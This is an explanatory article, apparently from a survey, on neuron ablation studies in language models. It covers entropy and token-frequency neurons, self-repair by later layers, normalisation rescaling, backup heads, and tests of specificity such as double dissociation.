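In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the model can either copy "Italy" or answer "France" from what it learned in training. In Phi-1.5, they mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons, less than 0.2% of the last layer's neurons. The ablated model still copied in 99.5% of the cases where the intact model had copied, and the same percentage of answers based on the model's own knowledge stayed that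 way. Of the answers that had been neither, 2.5% switched to the copied word, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random sets of the same size.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in suppressing copying. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is tiny, as expected of neurons that mostly change confidence. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall rate of switching was only at about the 91st and 92nd percentiles of the random sets. They also found that Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons have smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights aren't a reliable way to find them.

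On a question-answering dataset, *INTRYGUE* (2026) mean-ablated 30 entropy neurons and consistently lowered the entropy of the model's answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. However, entropy neurons may not explain why chatbots differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. But neurons with the same weights can still be more active in one model than in the other, so comparing activations, or ablating the neurons in both models, would be a better test.

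### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons in the last layer, which act directly on the logits. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a model is unsure what comes next, its prediction tends to resemble the overall token frequencies, so moving the prediction towards or away from those frequencies is another way to change the model's confidence.

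The test is similar to the one for normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues computed the log frequency of every token and subtracted the average to get a direction in logit space. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss, then measured it again after restoring the logits' original component along that direction. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring this component removed about 60% of the effect for some neurons.

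In Pythia 410M, one of these neurons lowers the logits of common words and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the overall word frequencies, because the model otherwise gives common words more probability than their frequencies justify. The neuron makes the model less confident in correct predictions on ordinary text, but more confident on repeated passages, where cutting the neuron back raises the entropy. Knowing which direction a neuron writes in therefore isn't enough to predict its effect on confidence.

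*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that the word-frequency direction is spread over many coordinates of the final stream, with none dominating. On this account, a token-frequency neuron adjusts how heavily the model relies on word frequencies but doesn't store them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) searches for related neurons differently, by ablating neurons and measuring the change in loss on rare tokens. That search could also find a neuron that recognises a topic with a few rare words, so the two methods may not find the same neurons.

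### When later layers offset a removal

When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, they often found that later blocks reduced the damage, even though those blocks received an incomplete input.

They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention output or MLP output with outputs from 15 other prompts and recorded the logit of the model's original top answer. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect because later blocks compensated for part of the replacement's effect, which researchers call self-repair.

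For example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP blocks, which push down the logit of the top answer in the intact model, pushed it down less after the ablation. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the recovery came from the MLP blocks.

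Some researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from dropout. McGrath and colleagues' model had no dropout in training, so dropout can't be necessary.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text after much smaller ablations, of one attention head at a time. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

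If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct logit.

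Individual MLP neurons did part of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most in the last layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's output and did so less after the ablation. But choosing the best of 11,008 neurons separately for each token will always turn up some large values, and many other neurons changed in ways that cancelled out. The compensating neurons also differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

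### Is rescaling a kind of repair?

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads with no later blocks to compensate for them. The cause was the final normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. If the scale factor falls from S to S′, the change in the correct token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

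Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, whereas it would change by −0.5 if the scale stayed fixed. The 2% change in scale therefore appears to repair more than half of the damage.

However, the scale factor raises the other large logits too. Suppose the closest rival has a logit of 14 and the head didn't affect it. The correct token led by 1.0 before the ablation. Afterwards the logits are 14.79 and 14.28, so the lead is 0.51, compared with 0.50 if the scale had been frozen. The change in scale therefore restores hardly any of the lost lead over the rival, although it restores more of the lead over the thousands of tokens with logits near zero.

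Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, and it is probably too high because they counted negative values as zero. Studies that measure the logit gap between two answers find a much smaller effect from rescaling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Of the 0.97 logits recovered, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the correct name and 0.51 from other heads and MLP blocks, leaving about 0.14 for the normalisation.

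The type of ablation also affects how often the residual stream gets shorter. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream got shorter on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, 99% when they replaced it with the mean, and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

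### Do models have real backups?

Rescaling can't account for everything. Gupta and colleagues ablated heads that supply the correct name in Pythia models, choosing them to remove about 0.8 logits of direct support. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected later heads at their original outputs. These later heads included both suppressing heads and heads that had contributed more after the first ablation. The table shows how much the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell in four of the six models.

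| Model | Direct support removed | Lead lost, later heads free to respond | Lead lost, selected heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, the correct name's lead grew slightly after the ablation, so the total effect doesn't show that the ablated heads supported the answer. In the larger models, most of the damage reached the output, although the later heads offset some of it. A smaller total effect in a smaller model therefore doesn't mean that the ablated part mattered less.

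*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports similar evidence from GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads that supply the name lowers the name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. The lead falls much further if the heads the method identifies as backups are also held at their original outputs. Freezing the normalisation made the backups easier to detect, so rescaling didn't create them.

These studies all ablated attention heads, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*) ablated MLP neurons. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer, instead of just removing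 the neurons.

Most of the units tested in later layers changed steadily as the signal weakened, whereas a backup that switched on only when the signal was gone would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 units, mainly neurons and similar directions, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these gave more support to the original answer as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

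Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because units that oppose a signal in the intact model stop opposing it when the signal is removed. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because a unit that goes from −1 to 0 when the signal disappears has the same slope as one that goes from 0 to 1, but only the first was opposing the signal. The second is a backup, even if it responds gradually. Many of the units they highlight opposed the answer in the intact models, which supports their account for this task. But they chose the units for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for neurons in general.

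Their method also shows how an ablation can trigger a response that has little to do with repair. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so that 2 is neutral. Setting it to zero on a true statement may send later neurons a strong signal for "false", because zero is well below even the usual value for a false statement. A later neuron that always pushes against the first neuron's signal would then push towards "true", and the researcher would record self-repair.

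Rushing and Nanda likewise warn that some self-repair may be an accidental result of the unnatural activations that ablations create. It would be odd for a model to learn to survive ablations, which never happen in normal use. Self-repair may occur because several heads can do the same job, and the later ones do it only if it still needs doing. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the stream that the main heads normally read, the backups began supplying the name, which supports this explanation. But they also mention heads that don't seem to have backups, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the explanation can't cover every head.

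Comparing the direct and total effects can reveal self-repair when the neuron is in a late layer, but it is much less useful when the neuron is in an early one. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because nearly everything they contribute passes through later blocks. To find out whether those blocks compensate for removing an early neuron, a researcher has to freeze them selectively, as Gupta and colleagues did, and see whether the damage grows.

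## Does a large effect show what a neuron is for?

Holding later layers fixed can show how much a neuron contributes to a prediction, but not what it contributes. Researchers often infer that a set of neurons performs a task because removing the set greatly worsens the model's performance on that task. This is one explanation of the measured harm, but at least four others fit the measurement just as well.

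### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Possible example | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| S performs A | Neurons that work out the last digit of a sum | Wrong answers follow a predictable pattern, and unrelated tasks hardly suffer |
| S supports everything | The units behind a Llama model's spikes | Every task suffers |
| S does several jobs | A neuron that responds to both sums and dates | A few other tasks suffer too |
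| S carries a signal that others need | A neuron that marks a text as arithmetic | Sums suffer, but swapping S's activations between two sums changes nothing |
| The replacement value does the damage | A neuron whose activation is never near zero | A better replacement value does much less damage |

We would expect a large drop on A in all five cases, so the drop alone gives little reason to prefer any of them. If Qin and colleagues had tested Qwen2.5-72B only on arithmetic, they could have called their three critical units arithmetic units.

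Suppose one neuron is active when the prompt contains "63", and later neurons use its output to do the addition. Removing the first neuron makes the sum wrong, just as removing the later ones does, even though the first neuron doesn't do the addition. The distinction between carrying a signal and performing a task isn't sharp, however, because every neuron passes something on to later ones, and no small set performs a whole task without attention and the other layers. A narrow claim, such as "this neuron is active when the sum is even", is therefore much easier to test than "this neuron does addition".

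### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that the inference can go badly wrong in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time to check whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for only one or two of the games.

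Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two binary digits. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that game happened to depend on that part and the other two games did not. The usual inference, that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong, is therefore wrong. Jonas and Kording doubted that such a finding would carry over to a fourth game.

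One good objection to this comparison is that the chip runs whatever program is in its memory, so the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall is in the programs, not the transistors. A language model has no separate program, and whatever it has learned about Danish or addition is in its weights, so some of its neurons could matter only for Danish.

The test was also crude, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started. A faulty adder should produce much more informative errors, such as sums that are wrong in one particular digit. And they used only three games. If a transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong by accident, testing it on forty more games will probably show that.

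These replies defend better lesion experiments rather than the inference from a large effect alone to what a part is for. They also don't answer the paper's point that even a transistor that really mattered for only one game would still be part of an adder, and the lesion would not show this.

### Specificity and double dissociation

Let D_A(S) be the drop in accuracy on task A when a researcher removes a set of neurons S. The simplest test of specificity compares D_A(S) with D_B(S), the drop on another task B. If D_A(S) is large and D_B(S) is close to zero, S doesn't support every task.

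Even if removing a set of neurons hurts arithmetic more than grammar, the difference could come from the tasks. Suppose a model only barely solves three-digit sums but handles simple grammar easily. Removing almost any 2,000 neurons might lower its score by 30 points on sums and 2 on grammar, so almost any set of that size would look specific to arithmetic.

A double dissociation deals with this by adding a second set, T, with the opposite effect:

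- D_A(S) is large and D_B(S) is small
- D_B(T) is large and D_A(T) is small

If sums were simply easier to disrupt than grammar, ablating T should also have harmed sums more than grammar. Neurologists use the same logic. Damage to the brain's language regions can severely impair a patient's language while leaving formal reasoning intact, and the case for separate systems is much stronger if other patients lose formal reasoning but keep their language.

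A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different neurons, but not that the model carries them out in different ways. For example, a model might add by looking up answers in a memorised table, with separate neurons for each entry. Removing the neurons for 3 + 4 would spoil only that sum, and removing those for 8 + 5 would spoil only that one. This would be a perfect double dissociation, even though the model does both sums by the same method.

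### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues ran an unusually broad test of specificity, using 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists link to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. One physical task is to judge whether a hollow rubber duck floats or sinks, and one social task is to judge how Ali feels after winning a competition. Every item has an altered version with a different correct answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15.

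For each task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two versions by the gradient. They selected the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Then they ran a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from that task's altered items. They excluded damage to the task used to select the neurons, because selecting them this way makes large damage almost certain. This left 2,070 pairs of tasks.

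Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons, own domain | Own neurons, other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
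| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the two averages are 19.1 and 2.4 points. The contrast for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant.

Language shows the clearest double dissociation, because ablating its neurons hardly affects the other three domains and ablating theirs hardly affects language. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With its physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences with false conclusions. This example covers only one question, and they had to ablate 5% of the neurons to make the effects visible.

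Larger sets are less specific. The table shows average drops in Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain counting equally:

| Share of neurons replaced | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Whether a set of neurons can be called specific to language depends on the size of the set, because ablating a set large enough to nearly halve accuracy in its own domain also does considerable harm in other domains.

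### What the 46 tasks leave open

The small drops in other domains are strong evidence that the top neurons don't support everything the model does. The scoring method also excludes a neuron that only marks a text as arithmetic, since its activation would be the same on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The replacement value greatly affects the size of the drops, but the contrast between domains remains whether activations are replaced with zeros or means.

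Some neurons seem to have several functions. Going by the paper's overlap figures, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share 0.1%, so the overlap between domains, though small, is about sixty times what chance would produce.

Another possibility is that some of the neurons are specific to kinds of answer rather than kinds of reasoning. Many of the formal tasks have a number as the answer, while the language tasks have an ordinary word with the right ending. A neuron in a late layer that raises the probability of one digit over another would matter for sums, equations and code, even if it took no part in working out the result.

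Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain their grouping. Four measures of similarity between the prompts recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons did, and the effect of domain remained after they adjusted for each measure. However, they did not compare the answers. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which fails the reasoning tasks, and found only a split between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer grouping depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. But for most items, GPT-2 Small ranked the same answer higher in both versions, so neurons that favour one answer over the other would also have scored low in it.

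Asking the models to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option would help to settle whether the arithmetic neurons only choose digits. If ablating them still had a large effect when the answer was "C", they would be doing more than that.

### Specific to the task, but different for each example

Li and Subramani reach a similar conclusion about specificity, with a complication. They scored neurons using two gradient-based methods. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, then defined the task's set as the neurons selected for at least half of the examples. They did the same with larger units, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

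They report two numbers. Coverage is the share of an example's neurons that belong to the task's set. The specificity gap is

gap(A) = D_A(A's set) − average of D_A(another task's set)

Every term in the gap concerns the same task, so a task's general fragility mostly cancels out.

| Units | Scoring method | Median coverage | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
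| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The sets of heads and blocks show why testing only one task can mislead. They recur from example to example, and for most tasks removing them does more harm than removing random ones. But removing another task's set harms addition about as much as removing addition's own set, so a test on addition alone would wrongly suggest that the components in its set are specific to addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which puts most of its attention on the start of the text.

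Neurons show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons harms performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the task's set contains only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example. That share falls below 2% if a neuron must matter in 75% of the task's examples, instead of 50%, to be included in the set.

### How the two studies fit together

Han and colleagues appear to have found stable groups of neurons for each domain, while Li and Subramani appear to have found hardly any stable neurons. The results are compatible, partly because coverage counts neurons regardless of how much each one matters.

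Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons, so each example's top 10% contains nearly 24,000. Most of them probably matter very little. The shared sets average 2,242 neurons, but removing a task's own set reduces accuracy to zero on addition and by 55–72% on three other tasks. Removing another task's set reduces accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%. A small part of each example's set therefore accounts for much of the damage.

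Different neurons matter for different examples. Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to a particular last digit. Such a neuron can reasonably be called an addition neuron, but it may be important for only a tenth of sums. Li and Subramani would exclude it because it isn't important on at least half of the examples. Han and colleagues add up scores over all examples, so a neuron that matters a lot on a tenth of them can still rank in the top 0.1%.

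The results for larger units also fit this account. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for their four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, so zeroing a whole block removes neurons for many tasks at once. Even if the block contains specialised neurons, zeroing it could easily show no specificity.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the two teams used models of very different sizes and almost entirely different tasks. A useful check would be to take the top 0.1% of neurons for each domain and report the share of examples on which each neuron has a high score. If most of them matter on only a few examples, then each problem uses only a few of the "arithmetic neurons", and the set is more like a store of specific information than a general mechanism for doing arithmetic.

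The exception was the task with sentences like the one about Mary and John, where removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this further in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top 10% lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary between examples. Some of the difference may be due to the number of features removed, because an example's top 10% contained roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features.

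The two scoring methods also produced rather different sets of neurons for the same task, with an overlap of 0.16 (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either). Ablating either set did serious damage that was specific to the task, so neither can be called the only set of neurons for it.

### Culture and grammar

Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied the same logic to text from different cultures in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons in four models that are active mainly on text from one of six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). They then zeroed each culture's neurons and measured the change in perplexity on text from all six. The resulting six-by-six grid can be used to check any two cultures for a double dissociation.

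The large increases are on the diagonal, where the neurons and the text belong to the same culture. The other cells show minimal changes, and ablating random sets of neurons of the same size has a negligible effect.

The method selects neurons that are rarely active on other cultures' text. Zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero can't have much effect, so the selection largely guarantees the empty cells outside the diagonal, where effects are small. The large effects on the diagonal are the real finding because the selection doesn't guarantee them.

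Culture is also hard to separate from language. Namazifard and Galke excluded the culture neurons that their method had also marked as specific to the matching language. The remaining culture neurons, about 57% of the original set, still accounted for about 76% of the effect. But the method counts a neuron as language-specific only if it is among the most selective 1%, so a neuron just below the cutoff is treated as purely cultural. Asking about Danish customs in English, with the Danish neurons ablated, would separate the two much better.

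Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose 5,228 neurons in Llama-3-8B, 1.1% of the total, whose influence on the next word depended on whether that word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They then disabled all of them and counted how often the model's next word changed to a different part of speech. Averaged over the four classes, this happened in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when they disabled random neurons from the same layers.

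| Part of speech originally predicted | Chosen neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

These neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show that they are for grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues first selected the 5% of neurons in each layer with the most influence on the prediction, so disabling any set of them is likely to disrupt the model. A model whose output had drifted off topic or turned into nonsense would often switch to another part of speech as well. The researchers tested no other ability, and they disabled the neurons for all four classes together. Disabling only the verb neurons and then checking nouns would properly test specificity with little extra work.

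### When removal misses what a neuron encodes

Ablating units can also do almost no harm even when they carry the very information the researcher is looking for. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, using multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in many languages. Their units are the 768 coordinates of each word's vector between layers, not MLP neurons.

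They ranked the coordinates by how much their average values differ between, for example, masculine and feminine words in Spanish. Then they took the top 50 at layer 2 and changed them in two ways. One was to set them to zero. The other was to shift them towards the opposite gender:

new value = old value + α × (average for the opposite gender − average for the word's own gender)

The factor α is 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and falls towards 0 down the ranking.

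| Change to the same 50 coordinates | Wrong words | Right word, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted towards the opposite gender | 49% | 37% |

Someone who ran only the ablation would have concluded that these coordinates have nothing to do with gender. The shift shows that later layers do respond to them, mostly as one would predict. In about three quarters of the errors, the model produced the same word in the wrong gender.

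Ablation failed here for at least two reasons. Other coordinates probably carry the same information. In most cases Antverg and Belinkov tested, they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates at layer 2 without changing the output. The task was also easy because they didn't mask the words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it could see.

A shift has its own weakness. Suppose ten units each output +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and the later layers add these outputs, giving a total of 10 for a feminine word.

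- Zeroing three units leaves 7, which still indicates feminine.
- Giving the three units their normal masculine value leaves 7 − 3 = 4, which also indicates feminine.
- Shifting each of the three by eight times the normal difference, from +1 to −15, gives 7 − 45 = −38, which indicates masculine.

Only the exaggerated change alters the output. This shows that changing these neurons can influence the model, but not that the model depends on them for ordinary words. Antverg and Belinkov chose a factor of 8 because smaller factors produced fewer errors of the predicted kind.

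Shifting the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect, but this is weak evidence against a general disturbance. The ranking puts coordinates with nearly equal averages at the bottom, so the formula barely moves them. A fairer control would move other coordinates as far as the top-ranked ones.

Similarly, giving the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B their values from an altered problem did far more damage than zeroing them. The neurons took all these values naturally, so exaggerated activations can't explain the difference. The model still performs fairly well without the neurons' information, but when they carry the wrong information, its output often reflects it.

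### Tests that support a claim about role

Since removal and replacement answer different questions, a convincing claim about a neuron's role needs several kinds of evidence.

Sufficiency tests, like the one Shilov and colleagues ran on their six neurons after "an", show whether the computation also requires the neurons neighbouring S.

Changing a neuron's activation by degrees helps to distinguish a neuron that carries a signal from one that only supports the model's computation. If a neuron represents how confident the model is that a statement is true, raising its activation step by step should shift the answer step by step. Ahmad and colleagues changed activations in this way. Halving the activations of Qin and colleagues' critical units does little damage, so those units look more like supports.

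Predicted errors are probably the most informative of these tests, because few other explanations can account for them. Almost any damage lowers accuracy on sums, but few kinds of damage make a model answer 109 or 111 instead of 110 while avoiding 108 and 112. Feucht and colleagues saw a shift towards such neighbouring answers when they removed two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones. The 37% of words with only their gender wrong are similar evidence. Researchers should write down the error they expect before running the experiment, since it's easy to find a pattern in mistakes afterwards.

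Testing a neuron on different kinds of input helps show whether its large effect reflects its function or an accident of the original test. Fresh sentences from the same template aren't enough, because they may share the accident that made the neuron look important. The 28 neurons studied by Feucht and colleagues matter for plain addition and also for problems about weekdays, months and hours, where the wording and answers are quite different. This makes it much more likely that the neurons help to add than that they merely favour digits.

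A claim about what neurons do can hold on new inputs but fail in new models. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models and found neurons in each that respond selectively to the agent of a sentence (the person or thing that acts). They zeroed these neurons' weights, trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and scored the answers about agents. The score fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones.

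A neuron can therefore respond to agents without being needed to identify them. Each of those figures comes from a single training run, but Griffiths and Musolesi saw a similar change with size in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using five runs and random neurons as controls. The additional training makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may learn to compensate for the missing neurons.

### Why a small effect doesn't rule out a role

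A small effect is even weaker evidence about a neuron's function than a large one. Other neurons may carry the same information, as in multilingual BERT, or later layers may compensate for the ablation. The neuron may help on some tokens and hurt on others, so average loss hardly changes. It may matter only for text missing from the test set, such as chemical names. The replacement value may also be so close to the neuron's usual activation that the ablation changed almost nothing.

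Removing neurons can hardly lower a score that is already near zero. Griffiths and Musolesi report that removing neurons selective for locations had no effect at any of their four model sizes, and suggest that the models may lack specialised neurons for locations. But the intact models scored only between 0% and 3.6% on questions about locations, so removing such neurons could hardly have lowered the scores even if the models had them.

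To argue that a neuron has no role in a task, a researcher would need to show that the test could have detected one. The intact model should do well on the task, the neuron should be active on the inputs, and removing some other neurons should clearly hurt performance. The researcher should also remove the neuron together with others likely to compensate for it and, separately, replace its activations with those from inputs that have a different answer. If none of these changes to the neuron affects the output, a role in that task is unlikely, though the neuron may still have one in another task.
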